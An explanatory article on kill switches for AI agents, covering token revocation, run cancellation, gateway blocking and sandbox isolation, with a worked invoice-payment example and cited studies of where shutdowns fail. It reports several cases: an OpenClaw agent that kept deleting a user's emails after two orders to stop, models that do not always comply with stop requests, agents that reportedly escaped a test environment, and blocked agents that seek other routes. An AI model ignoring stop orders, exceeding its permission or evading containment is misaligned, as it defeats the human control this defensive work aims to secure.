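# Runtime kill switches for AI agents: isolating the system an agent runs on and recording whether the shutdown worked

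## What is a kill switch for an AI agent?

A kill switch for an AI agent is a mechanism outside the agent that lets an authorised person or rule stop it while it is running. An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it use tools, accounts and files to carry out a task, rather than only answer questions as a chatbot does. TechTarget, a technology trade publication, compares the switch to the red emergency-stop button beside a factory machine. The comparison is only partly accurate because a factory machine is in one place, whereas an agent usually runs across several computers, some of which belong to other companies, so stopping one may leave the others working.

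People also use "kill switch" to mean a way of shutting down a powerful model everywhere at once. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, calls a universal switch "near impossible to implement today" and advises IT teams to control their own agents. An operator's kill switch is narrower. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent, and the switch stops one of its own agents that is already in production and working with real accounts.

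### The parts of an agent

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* divides an agent into a model and a harness. The model, usually a large language model, takes in text and produces text, but cannot pay a bill by itself. The harness is the software around the model. It sends the model information, reads the reply, carries out the action named in the reply, and sends back the result. This cycle repeats until the task is done or something interrupts it.

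What the harness can do depends on what the operator has connected to it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the agency wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, lists external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows alongside the model, together with the privileges that let the agent act on other systems. Some agents can also start sub-agents to handle parts of a task. To use a tool the agent needs credentials, such as a key or token that shows a service that the caller has permission. And all of this has to execute somewhere. The runtime system is the process, container, virtual machine or host on which the agent executes, with the network connections these hold. (A container is a walled-off space in which a program runs beside others on the same machine.)

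In a hypothetical example, a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The harness runs in a container on a host that also runs two other healthy agents. The model runs on an outside provider's servers, so the harness sends each invoice over the network and receives the next action in return. When that action is a payment, the harness calls a payment tool through a gateway, a service that can refuse the call. The harness presents an access token that expires 60 minutes after it is issued. Work scheduled for later, such as a payment due on Friday, goes into a job queue, and a second host takes jobs from the queue and runs them.

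The agent starts paying invoices that it has already paid. Someone in the finance department notices and has to decide what to switch off.

Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar scenario, in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow inherits that access and approves payments without setting off an alert. The audit logs look legitimate because every action carries the agent's own identity.

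### Kinds of stop

The finance department has several options, and people describe most of them as "stopping the agent". They act on different things.

| Measure | What it acts on | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent to stop | The text that the model reads | Someone types an order to stop into the agent's chat window |
| Cancelling its run | The harness's cycle of requests and actions | The harness asks the model for no further actions |
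| Revoking its access | Its identity, tokens or permissions | The gateway should refuse the agent's next payment call |
| Ending its process | The running program | The host's operating system ends the process in the container |
| Isolating its runtime system | Connections to networks, tools or the model | The container can no longer reach the gateway or the model provider |
| Throttling it | The rate at which it may act | The gateway admits one payment call a minute |
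| Rolling back its effects | Changes it has already made | The company recalls or reverses the duplicate payments |

Trade usage is looser than this. TechTarget uses "hard stop" to mean terminating network connections and containers and revoking access and cryptographic keys, all at once, and its account of isolation also includes revoking access. Revocation and isolation deserve separate names, even though an operator may well want to do all of these together, because they depend on different machines. Revocation works only if the services that accept the agent's token receive the change and reject the token. Isolation works at the agent's end, so a container with no route to the gateway can't reach it, even if the gateway would have accepted the call. However, an isolated process may still be running and able to continue if someone restores the connection.

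Throttling and rollback, the last two rows of the table, do not stop an agent. A throttled agent keeps paying invoices, but more slowly. Rollback applies to payments already made and doesn't prevent the next one. The table includes both because operators use them in the same emergencies as the other methods.

"Rollback" also has two senses. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends it as a way to return a system to known-good agent behaviour, which in practice means restoring an earlier version of the agent. TechTarget uses the word for reversing changes to databases and files as well. Restoring last month's version of the invoice agent may fix the fault, but it does not recover money the agent has already paid out.

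A kill switch can be automatic. TechTarget describes circuit breakers, which are rules that halt or isolate an agent when a metric such as its spending passes a limit. It treats the manual button as a last resort for faults that these rules miss. It also describes a milder option, the session quarantine, which suspends one problematic thread or transaction queue while the agent keeps running, so that staff can correct the fault and resume.

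### Ordered, carried out, effective

Suppose that the head of finance chooses revocation and gives the order at ten o'clock. The company's identity service records that the agent's token is no longer valid. Someone has now ordered a stop, but it is carried out only when the gateway begins to refuse the agent's calls. Even then, duplicate payments may still be leaving the company's account. A dashboard that shows "revoked" may be reporting only the order.

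*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides a revocation into six stages: (1) the issuer records it; (2) the sender queues a message about it; (3) the receiving system acknowledges the message; (4) the receiving system stores the message; (5) every gateway concerned starts enforcing the refusal; and (6) no forbidden effect occurs during a stated period afterwards. An effect is a change that the agent makes outside itself, such as a payment or an altered record. The first stage corresponds to the order, the next three track only the message's progress, and the fifth corresponds to carrying out the order. The sixth is the outcome that the operator wanted.

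The main experiment used sixteen cloud hosts with eight gateways. Two receivers accepted revocation messages, and each controlled four gateways. The experimenters then blocked only the link between one receiver and its four gateways. The receiver still accepted each revocation, returned a success code and stored the message, but its gateways had not received it and continued to honour the old permission. In each of thirty rounds, 112 of the 225 test calls made after the revocation went through and changed a file or a database record. A second run of thirty rounds on separately built machines produced the same count. With the link intact, no calls went through.

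Liu and colleagues caused the fault on purpose and assigned 112 of the calls to the cut-off gateways in advance, so the figure of 112 does not estimate how often revocation fails in practice. The experiment does show that a revocation can be acknowledged even when it fails completely at half the gateways. They also tried the same kind of fault with a live agent, which could see each result and choose its next call. The gateways denied all 31 of the agent's later calls when the revocation reached them. When it reached only the receivers, the agent made 344 more calls and produced 145 effects.

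A shutdown can also fail between the last two stages, even if every gateway has worked. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*, an opinion piece, considers an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, and the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to halt. In the invoice example, Friday's payment is in a queue that a different host serves, so it will stay there even if the gateway refuses everything from the agent's container.

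Duplicate payments can cease for reasons unrelated to the stop, so checking the bank account without checking the gateway isn't enough. The agent may have run out of invoices, or the payment service may be down, and in either case the duplicates could resume later. Liu and colleagues therefore count a revocation as complete only when there is evidence both that every listed gateway enforced it and that no forbidden effects followed. Even then, the conclusion applies only to those gateways, the calls under test and that period.

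### Why the switch sits outside the agent

The easiest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop, but the agent may not obey. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, was running OpenClaw on a Mac mini at home. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that takes the initiative on its user's behalf (Krebs on Security, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, she asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting emails anyway, and continued after she told it twice, in different words, to stop.

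Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer. Afterwards, she told the agent that she could not get it to stop until she "killed all the processes on the host", according to International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The agent apologized and promised that it would not happen again.

These accounts are based on Yue's own posts, but they differ on the damage. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported for Fortune that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes it as attempting to delete emails. The accounts agree that typed commands failed to stop the agent and that ending the processes on the machine worked.

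Yue said the agent started deleting because it had lost her original instruction. The AI Incident Database entry attributes the loss to context compaction, in which an agent's software condenses a long working history so that it fits within what the model can read at once. The workflow had run without trouble for weeks on a small test inbox. The safeguard was a sentence in the agent's working text, and routine processing of that text removed it. A typed order to stop enters the same text. The harness may hold it until the current action finishes, or the model may read it and delete more anyway.

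*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models and found that they usually complied with a request to stop, though none did so in every scenario. That is not reliable enough for an emergency control, so the agent needs a switch outside it. TechTarget's stronger claim, that an agent with the option to ignore a kill switch will ignore it, goes too far. An outside switch may also be needed when the agent is not disobedient, because an attacker may be steering it or the harness may have hung partway through a payment.

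A cancel button built into the harness works regardless of what the model writes, but it fails if the harness fails, and the harness is part of the agent. TechTarget places the switch outside both the model and the harness, in a separate control system. The agent's credentials should not give access to that system, or the agent could undo the stop. In related advice, the Australian Signals Directorate tells operators to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges and to deny them write access to logs.

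If a kill switch reaches the agent over a network, a network fault can block the shutdown order and leave the agent running. TechTarget suggests that an agent should drop into a locked or limited mode when it loses contact with its control system. This protects against a runaway agent, but it also halts a healthy one whenever the connection fails.

The invoice agent is also a harder case than Yue's. She could end every process on the Mac mini because she owned the machine and was willing to lose whatever else was running on it. The same command on the invoice agent's host would also stop two healthy agents, and it would not affect the queued payments on the second host.

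### Why 2026 made this practical

Kill switches were not a pressing concern while agents mostly drafted text for someone to check. Concern grew as businesses gave agents authority to act, and it grew sharply after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* lists several laws on emergency shutdown that members of the US Congress have proposed since then.

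On 20 August, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises on computer security, published interim advice on autonomous AI systems. It told organisations to make sure they can halt autonomous activity immediately, and to cut network access and communication with the model's infrastructure where necessary, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. An operator who can only end a process, or only revoke a token, cannot do everything the advice calls for.

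Vendors have moved quickly to sell kill switches for AI agents. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes a product that lets an administrator stop an agent, keep it from relaunching on a chosen host and bar it from the company network. The article also mentions rival products from Straiker, JetStream Security and others. These accounts of the products are the vendors' own claims, and CrowdStrike's product will at first block execution only at the gateway, with blocking on the machine that runs the agent to follow "soon".

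## What keeps running after an agent's access is revoked or its run is cancelled?

The finance department's two least disruptive options are to revoke the invoice agent's access and to cancel its run. Neither disturbs the two healthy agents on the same host, but payments can continue after either one appears to have worked. A gateway may keep accepting a token the agent already holds, even though its access has been revoked. If the run is cancelled, the harness may stop waiting for a tool while the tool keeps working. Work the agent has already handed to other machines can continue after either step.

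### How long a token outlasts its revocation

The harness gets an access token by proving the agent's identity to an identity service, usually with a secret key. The token has an expiry time, and the harness attaches it to each call. The gateway allows a call if the token is genuine, covers the requested action and has not expired, so the identity service doesn't have to confirm the agent's identity each time.

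How long a gateway keeps accepting a revoked token depends on how it checks tokens. Some tokens contain the issuer's digital signature and an expiry time, so a gateway can check them without contacting another service. This is fast and works even when the identity service is down, but a gateway that checks nothing else will accept a revoked token until it expires. Other gateways check with the identity service that a token is still valid, but they often cache the answer and reuse it for a few minutes. Until the cached answer expires, they also accept a revoked token.

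Okta, which sells identity services, offers a kill switch for AI agents. In a support article current in June 2026, Okta instructed administrators to disable three components: the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server that issues its tokens. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens, but its existing tokens remain valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them. Nothing triggers the switch automatically, and Okta advised customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep a written procedure for staff to follow.

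Suppose the invoice agent makes 20 calls a minute, and the identity service issued its 60-minute token just before an administrator disabled all three components. If nobody revokes the token, the gateway can accept another 60 × 20 = 1,200 calls. If the administrator acts at a random point in the token's life, 30 minutes remain on average, which is enough for 600 calls. Many of these calls would only look up a supplier or read an invoice, so 1,200 is the maximum number of calls, not an estimate of duplicate payments. If the administrator does revoke the token and the gateway checks with the identity service, the limit depends on how long the gateway caches the answers. With a five-minute cache, it could still accept 100 calls.

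Shortening a token's lifetime lowers the maximum number of calls in proportion, so a five-minute token would also allow at most 100 calls. But an agent that works for hours then has to keep renewing its token, often with a second, longer-lived credential called a refresh token. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, warns that long-running tasks may outlive their first access tokens and need a secure way to refresh them. In an emergency, operators also have to revoke the refresh token, since the harness could otherwise use it to get another access token. Short lifetimes also make agents that are working normally more dependent on the identity service, because an outage longer than five minutes would stop them all.

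In July, Okta (2026) introduced Agent Gateway, which sits between agents and their tools and issues short-lived credentials as needed. An administrator can revoke one agent's access there without interrupting the others, but Okta promised only that this blocks new connections. The gateway was available only as a research release, on request. By September, Okta was planning a kill switch that would revoke active tokens and end sessions when an administrator deactivates an agent, according to SC Media's *Okta enhances AI agent security with new platform features and Blueprint Alliance*. That would deal with the leftover tokens.

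Okta promises more in its marketing than in its support article. A product page calls deactivation an "instant kill switch", and Okta's blueprint for agent security claims that its Universal Logout feature can instantly revoke all of an agent's access tokens. These claims may describe a different control from the one in the support article. An administrator needs to know before an emergency which control the button triggers.

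Microsoft also offers a policy, described in *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, that blocks the issuing of access tokens requested with an agent's identity. Microsoft recommends running such policies in report-only mode first to see what they would affect. This is sensible, but a policy doesn't block any tokens while it is in report-only mode.

### Ending a session and removing an identity

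An agent's session is the set of tokens and connections it is using now. Its identity is the record and keys that let it sign in and start another session. If an administrator ends only the session, the harness can use the agent's key to sign in again, perhaps within seconds, since harnesses commonly renew tokens automatically. If the administrator disables only the identity, the agent can keep using its current token for up to an hour.

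To keep the agent out, an operator has to both block new tokens and revoke the current ones. Blocking should come first, because otherwise the harness could fetch a replacement token between the two steps.

Removing an agent's identity may also leave some of its access in place. Deactivating an agent does not affect its ownership, credentials or linked applications, according to Okta's guide to agent statuses. Deleting the agent removes it from Okta but leaves it in the provider's application, and administrators cannot delete imported agents. Some agents also hold keys that the identity service never issued. According to Okta's July announcement, IT teams often give third-party agents static credentials because they cannot easily change the agents' code to work with the company's identity system. If the payment provider had given the invoice agent such a key, the key would still work after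 the agent was disabled in Okta.

### Work that has already left the agent

Even a revocation that works perfectly leaves Friday's payment in the job queue.

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) use "carrier" to mean anything that can preserve, pass on or exercise an agent's authority. Their examples include child processes, delegated credentials, queue records, timers, reservations and retry records. Each kind of outstanding work can outlast a revocation for a different reason.

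| Kind of outstanding work | What it might be for the invoice agent | Why it can outlast the agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Queued job | Friday's payment | The second host runs it, perhaps with a credential of its own |
| Timer or scheduled trigger | A rule that starts a batch of payments every Monday | The scheduler creates a new job each time |
| Retry record | A failed payment that the payment tool will attempt again | The tool accepted the request before the revocation |
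| Sub-agent | A helper that checks suppliers' bank details | It has its own process and may have its own token |
| Derived credential | A token that the helper obtained through the invoice agent's authority | The identity service may treat it as a separate token |
| Pending operation | A transfer for which the payment provider has reserved funds | The provider may not check the token again before completing it |

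How much is left to stop depends on how far a task has progressed. Zhu and Wang point out that an operator can often simply discard a task that the agent has only proposed. Once another system has accepted the task, it may remain in a queue. A task in progress may have passed credentials to others, and one that is nearly finished may complete before the cancellation reaches it.

They put several of these problems together in a counterexample, an imagined case in which every sign of a successful stop is present and the conclusion is still wrong:

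1. Before the shutdown, the agent's work puts a message in a durable queue, which keeps messages through a restart, and creates a reservation with an outside provider.
2. The system in charge of the shutdown requests cancellation and receives a successful response.
3. It revokes the token that began the task.
4. It observes that the agent's local process has exited.
5. A remote worker takes the message from the queue and converts the reservation into a completed effect.

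Steps 2 to 4 are accurate, since the task accepted the cancellation, the token is invalid and the process has ended. But the queue had accepted the message before any of this happened, and the remote worker can finish the job without the token or the process. For the invoice agent, the message is Friday's payment, the worker is the second host, and the reservation is money the payment provider has set aside.

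In Zhu and Wang's example, the remote worker also has permission to do jobs for somebody else, so shutting it down would interrupt legitimate work. But if it were left running, it would finish the stopped agent's jobs. The operator has to separate the two sets of jobs, which requires a record of whose authority each job uses.

Their own remedy is to reject requests made under the old authority at the service that would carry them out. Each grant of authority has a generation number. To begin a shutdown, the system retires the current generation, a step they call a cut, so nobody can issue or delegate anything more under it. Each service that can produce an effect then installs a fence, a rule that rejects requests from the retired generation. The cut alone is insufficient because it only stops new permissions, and the queued payment already has one.

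Zhu and Wang tested the difference with a worker process that had an effect scheduled before anyone intervened. In every run, the worker acknowledged a cancellation and then presented the effect anyway. The receiving service accepted the late effect in both runs with cancellation alone and in the only run with cancellation and a cut. It rejected the effect in both runs that combined cancellation, a cut and a fence. The fence also held after a restart and against a process that had started with out-of-date records.

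These numbers are tiny, and the effects were inert records in a local file, with no real queue or payment provider, so the runs are better read as a worked demonstration than as a measurement. They still isolate the cause well, since the worker and the scheduled effect were the same each time and only the fence differed. The hard part in practice would be persuading an outside payment provider to install a fence. Where a provider offers no way to check or block outstanding work, Zhu and Wang's protocol leaves the shutdown's result undetermined.

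### What a cancelled run leaves behind

Cancelling a run usually only requests that the work stop. Zhu and Wang note this about two common protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents pass tasks to each other. Both allow a system to acknowledge a cancellation before the underlying work has stopped. Sometimes the work cannot be stopped because a remote service is already too far along with it.

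An operator might expect more from a cancel button in the agent's own harness. Developers usually build harnesses from a framework, a library that handles the cycle of model requests and tool calls. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested what six of these frameworks do when someone cancels a run or a deadline passes while a tool is running.

Each probe was a very small program written in the framework under test, with ordinary functions instead of an AI model making the agent's decisions. Leaving out the model made sense because its varying choices would have obscured the framework's behaviour, which the probes were meant to test. A tool's effect was a line added to a log, so Khan could see exactly when it happened. Before running each probe, he defined what would count as a failure. For cancellation, it was an effect that occurred after the calling program had been notified that the run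 was cancelled, and for timeouts, one that occurred after the framework had reported that time was up. Each result was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

| Framework | Cancelled with a tool on a worker thread | Cancelled with purely asynchronous code | Deadline passed with a tool running |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Effect still happened | Stopped | Effect still happened |
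| LlamaIndex Workflows | Effect still happened | No result given | Stopped |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Effect still happened | Stopped | Effect still happened |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Effect still happened | Stopped | Stopped, or framework refused the set-up |
| CrewAI | Effect still happened | No result given | Effect happened, and the error came only afterwards |
| LangGraph.js | Does not apply | Effect still happened | Effect still happened |

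All five Python frameworks failed the worker-thread probe because of how Python programs handle several jobs at once. A harness typically runs on an event loop, which works on one job until that job has to wait, then switches to another. Code written for an event loop is called asynchronous, and it has marked points where it hands control back to the loop. Cancellation takes effect at those points, where the loop raises an error inside the job and stops it.

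Many tools are not written this way. An ordinary function that calls a bank and waits for the reply would freeze the whole loop, so the framework moves it to a worker thread, a separate line of execution in the same process, and the loop waits for the result. When someone cancels the run, the loop stops waiting and immediately reports the cancellation to the calling program. The thread has no marked points where the loop can interrupt it, so it continues to the end of the function.

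So the finance department could cancel the invoice agent just after the harness has called the payment tool, see "cancelled" on the screen, and still have the payment go out two seconds later. If someone then pays the same invoice by hand, thinking the agent hadn't, the cancellation has caused another duplicate payment.

LangGraph.js failed even with purely asynchronous code, because JavaScript represents unfinished work as a "promise", which a program cannot interrupt from outside. The framework acknowledged the signal to abort, but the effect still happened. Khan found that the outcome depended on which language the framework uses and whether a tool runs on a thread, neither of which an operator could see on the screen.

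The timeout results differ more. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no time limit for a whole run in the tested versions, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program, and the effect still happened after it passed. CrewAI did not report the timeout until the tool had finished. This avoids a false report, but the caller waits past the deadline and the effect still happens. OpenAI's framework stopped asynchronous tools cleanly and did not allow developers to set its built-in time limit on tools it could not interrupt. That restriction is probably the most useful result in the table for framework designers, because developers discover the problem while writing the program.

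Khan argues that the controls' names and documentation lead operators to expect a firmer stop than they get, but he does not call these results bugs. He leaves it to each framework's maintainers to say whether the behaviour was deliberate. Approval controls show the same mismatch. In all five frameworks that can pause for a person's approval before an action, a parallel action went ahead during the pause.

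The probes show how late effects can happen, but not how often they happen in businesses. Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found thirteen incidents of the kinds he was studying, two of which concerned cancellation. In one, part of a LangGraph agent did not stop when cancelled. In the other, a LlamaIndex function ran to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out, even though LlamaIndex had passed Khan's timeout probe. He treats the count as a minimum, since most users who suffer a late effect will never report it, and some may never notice.

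Khan ranks late effects after cancellation as less serious than the approval failure, because the damage is limited to one effect already in progress. That limit applies per tool call, so an agent making several calls in parallel could leave several effects behind. The exposure is still much smaller than the 1,200 calls an unexpired token allows, but a single late effect could be the invoice agent's largest payment of the day.

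Restarting a stopped agent can repeat actions it has already taken. In both versions of LangGraph, a run that resumed after pausing for approval restarted the interrupted step and repeated any effects the step had already produced. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's framework kept a record of completed work and did not repeat it. Khan also reported a fault to LangGraph's developers in which a crash at a particular moment while saving progress makes the agent repeat a completed step on some machines but not others. Other developers reproduced the fault. Killing a process affects the framework in the same way as a crash, so an operator who kills the invoice agent and later restarts it could cause an invoice to be paid twice.

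### Why one Temporal task stopped and another did not

A natural response to these failures is to run agents on sturdier software. Temporal is a durable-execution engine, which records each completed step of a long job so that the job can resume correctly after a crash. Khan tested it with the same kinds of probe, allowing each task only one attempt so that automatic retries could not affect the results.

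Temporal did solve the problem of repeated work. After a forced restart, it did not repeat an effect that had happened before the interruption. Khan also cancelled two tasks that were identical except that only one sent heartbeats, which are short messages telling the Temporal server that a task is still working. Heartbeats are also the only channel that Temporal documents for telling a running task about a cancellation. The task that sent them learned of the cancellation and produced no effect. The other task could not learn of it, and its effect happened after the caller had received notice of the cancellation.

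Temporal's documentation describes this behavior, so Khan does not count it as a broken promise. The same goes for timeouts. A task that overran its deadline still produced its effect, and Temporal's log recorded the completion.

Heartbeats are worth adding to any tool that works through a long list, such as a batch of fifty payments, because they let the tool check for a cancellation between payments. They help much less with a single payment, because learning of the cancellation does not cancel a request already sent to the bank.

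### A gate outside the framework

Khan's proposed fix is a separate program, SoundGate, that decides whether each effect may happen. A short code wrapper surrounds every tool that can change something. Before the tool acts, the wrapper sends SoundGate the run's name and a key identifying the effect, such as "pay invoice 1047". The tool acts only if SoundGate replies with a release.

The gate checks each effect in a fixed order. It refuses the effect if someone has cancelled the run, if it has already released an effect with the same run and key, or if a person has rejected that effect. If the effect needs approval, the gate holds it until someone decides. Otherwise, the gate releases the effect.

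An operator can cancel a run at the gate without interrupting a thread. The payment tool's thread may keep working, but the gate will block any payment it tries to make. The gate's check for earlier releases also catches payments repeated after a restart, but only if the repeat has the same key as the original. A key based on the invoice number would meet this condition, whereas a new random key for each attempt would make every repeat look like a new payment.

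Khan connected the gate to all six frameworks, and it blocked every failure he had measured in them, including the late effects after cancellations and timeouts. It also worked with Temporal. The wrapper took 22 lines of Python or 42 of JavaScript and required no changes to the frameworks' code.

The delay the gate adds is negligible for an agent that pays invoices. Khan ran an agent through twenty customer-service episodes from a public benchmark with the gate and twenty without it. The gate released all twenty changes the agent submitted and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, with a maximum of 3.3. The episodes lasted between 30 and 40 seconds. A bare request to the gate and back on the same machine took about 53 microseconds. Khan acknowledges that twenty episodes are too few to show that the gate never hinders an agent, and he tested a gate that he designed himself.

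The gate can also fail. Khan's checks of its logic found two errors during development, one of which could have released the same effect twice. If the gate goes down, the wrapper must refuse every effect, because otherwise an outage would let agents bypass the switch. Every agent behind the gate then stops acting, including the healthy ones. A company may well accept that for payments but find it intolerable for an agent that answers customers.

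The gate's guarantees hold only if no effect can bypass it, a condition security engineers call complete mediation. If a developer adds a second payment tool and forgets the wrapper, that tool will keep working after any cancellation. Khan supplies a program that searches the code for unwrapped tools, but it can miss tools that are called indirectly or come from third-party libraries. He regards finding every unwrapped tool in a large system as the main effort the approach requires, much more than the 22 lines.

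The operating system can enforce the condition more strongly by blocking the tool's network connections to anything except the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time someone uses it, which is inconvenient but safe. Khan tested this with all five Python frameworks, and the operating system refused the connection each time. Blocking the network does not stop effects that travel through shared files or between programs on the same machine, so he added further restrictions for those.

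For the invoice agent, the worker on the second host would also have to request permission from the gate before making Friday's payment, using the name of the run that created the job. If it used its own run name, cancelling the agent's run would not affect the payment, because the gate keeps each run's cancellations separate. The gate also cannot recall an effect that it released before the cancellation, such as a future-dated payment that the second host has already sent to the provider.

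## How can the switch isolate the system the agent runs on?

A gate can block every payment the invoice agent attempts while the agent keeps running. Its harness can still read supplier records, send invoices to the model and call any tool the developers forgot to put behind the gate. Isolation cuts the connections the harness needs to do these things. But revoking the agent's access only changes a record in the identity service, so something has to turn that change into commands to the machines involved.

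### From revocation to isolation

An operator can set up a shutdown controller for this purpose. This is a program outside the agent that receives notice of revocations and sends out isolation commands. For the invoice agent, it would work in four steps:

1. The identity service sends the controller an event with the agent's identifier, the time of the revocation and the reason for it.
2. The controller looks up the identifier in the agent-to-system map and finds the container, the payment gateway, the connection to the model provider and the job queue.
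3. It sends a command to whatever manages each target. The container engine on the host gets an order to disconnect the container, for example, and the queue's scheduler gets an order to hold the agent's jobs.
4. Each of these replies that it has carried out the command or that it could not, or else it does not reply.

The event needs to include a reason because companies also revoke access routinely. A company that replaces its agents' keys every month does not want to disconnect a container each time.

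In step 2, a correct order can go to the wrong place. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga argues that the hard part of using a kill switch is knowing which agent to stop, and knowing it in time. Even when the switch targets the right agent, it has to send each system the right identifier, because the identity service, the container engine and the gateway may each use a different one for the same agent. A gateway that receives the wrong identifier may accept the command and block nothing.

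Liu and colleagues' experiment showed that a success code in step 4 may mean only that the command arrived. A missing reply is worse, and the controller should treat it as a failure. It could then move to a wider target. For example, if the container engine has not replied after ten seconds, the controller could cut off the whole host, even though this would also cut off the two healthy agents. The first event can also get lost, so the controller should regularly compare the list of revoked agents with what is actually running.

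In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a similar controller for agents under test. The test environment records all the work each agent starts or delegates, including scheduled tasks and the permissions they use. When a stopping condition is met, the controller uses these records to cancel tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. Revocation is therefore part of the shutdown rather than its trigger. Either arrangement can work in production, provided the agent cannot alter the records or the controller.

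### Points of isolation

The controller can cut the agent off at several points, which the table lists roughly from narrow to wide.

| Point of isolation | What it stops | What it leaves running | What happens to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model or tool gateway | Calls that pass through that gateway | The agent's process, calls by other routes, and queued work | Memory and files survive, and the gateway can log the calls it refuses |
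| Process | One running program | Child processes that outlive it, and any software that restarts it | Memory disappears, but files usually survive |
| Container or sandbox | Everything inside it, or only its connections | Other containers on the host, and work on other machines | Pausing or disconnecting it keeps the evidence, while deleting it usually destroys files as well as memory |
| Virtual machine | Everything inside the virtual machine | Work on other machines | A snapshot can keep both memory and files |
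| Host network | All traffic to and from the host | Every program on the host, including any local model | Memory and files survive, but new logs cannot reach a central store |
| Link to the model provider | New instructions from that provider's models | The harness, its current action, and queued work | Memory and files survive, and the provider may have its own logs |

Isolating more of the system does not always stop more of the agent's work. Even if the switch cut off the invoice agent's entire host, the second host would still send Friday's payment.

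### Blocking the agent at a gateway

MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, offers a kill switch at the gateway in front of the model. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes two policies on this gateway, called a model proxy. The first flags suspicious behaviour, and the second blocks the agent after a person reviews the flags and orders a quarantine. Both policies identify the agent from its signed access token. The second compares identifiers character by character, so an administrator has to configure both policies to take the identifier from the same part of the token.

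The quarantine blocks an agent only at model proxies that have the kill switch policy, which an administrator has to add to each proxy. The feature also works only on gateways that the customer manages. If the invoice agent can reach its model directly or through a proxy without the policy, the quarantine will not stop it.

When MuleSoft announced the product, it claimed much more than the documentation supports. It said that a quarantine blocks traffic at every model proxy simultaneously, that neighbouring agents refuse the quarantined agent's requests, and that a restore returns the agent to exactly its previous state. The documentation labels the restore button "Restore Model Access". Restoring access quickly is still valuable, because operators will act sooner if a false alarm does little harm. But restoring access to the model does not renew a token that has expired in the meantime or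 recall a payment that another machine has sent.

If the harness loses the model, it gets no new instructions, but it still has the last reply. If that reply named three payments, the harness might make all three. Blocking the payment gateway would prevent this, but the model would continue to run and might look for another way to pay. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that NVIDIA lists blocked actions among the things that can lead an agent to stray from its task. Lu similarly warns that when an agent's intended route fails, another service or agent may become useful to it.

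An operator who blocks an agent's tools should therefore cut its link to the model soon afterwards. The agent should also receive little information about why a tool call was refused. *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, by the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, describes a sandbox the company built for its own agents. The sandbox gives the agent the reason for each refusal so that it can find a permitted alternative. This makes sense during normal work, but an operator who is shutting an agent down doesn't want it to find an alternative.

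### Stopping a process or a sandbox

OpenShell, open-source software from the chipmaker NVIDIA, confines agents more closely by running each one in a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can use. The operating system's kernel, the core that controls access to the hardware, enforces these limits. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, they still apply when the agent runs code it has generated or starts child processes. This matters for a kill switch because a child process can keep running after its parent ends.

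Network traffic from the sandbox passes through a supervisor, which also keeps the real credentials. The supervisor adds a credential to a request only after checking that the agent may use both the network route and the credential. An invoice agent in such a sandbox would never have a payment key to copy elsewhere. For some kinds of traffic, the supervisor can also allow reads and block writes on the same service, so the agent could look up an invoice but not pay it.

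An operator could write a quarantine policy in advance and check it with OpenShell's policy prover. The prover uses formal logic to check whether a policy's permissions stay within a boundary, such as "no payments". If they don't, it identifies an action that would cross the boundary. It checks only the permissions included in its model. Operators are also limited in what they can change during an emergency because, according to NVIDIA's *Isolate AI coding agents like Pi with kernel-level policies*, changing the file-system rules requires recreating the sandbox.

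NVIDIA's product page describes this enforcement as outside the agent workload, but its technical documentation places the supervisor inside every sandbox workload, where it launches the agent as a restricted child process. Both descriptions can be correct if "outside" means outside the agent's own process. Still, an agent that broke through the restrictions might be able to interfere with the supervisor, so an operator should have another point of isolation further out.

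Ordinary containers have a similar weakness. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns that they share the host's kernel, so one kernel flaw can let an agent escape. If the invoice agent has already escaped, disconnecting its container will achieve little. For agents that run generated code, the paper recommends stronger isolation with either gVisor or Kata Containers. gVisor handles a container's requests to the operating system in a separate layer, which slows down programs that make many such requests. Kata Containers runs each small group of containers in a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel.

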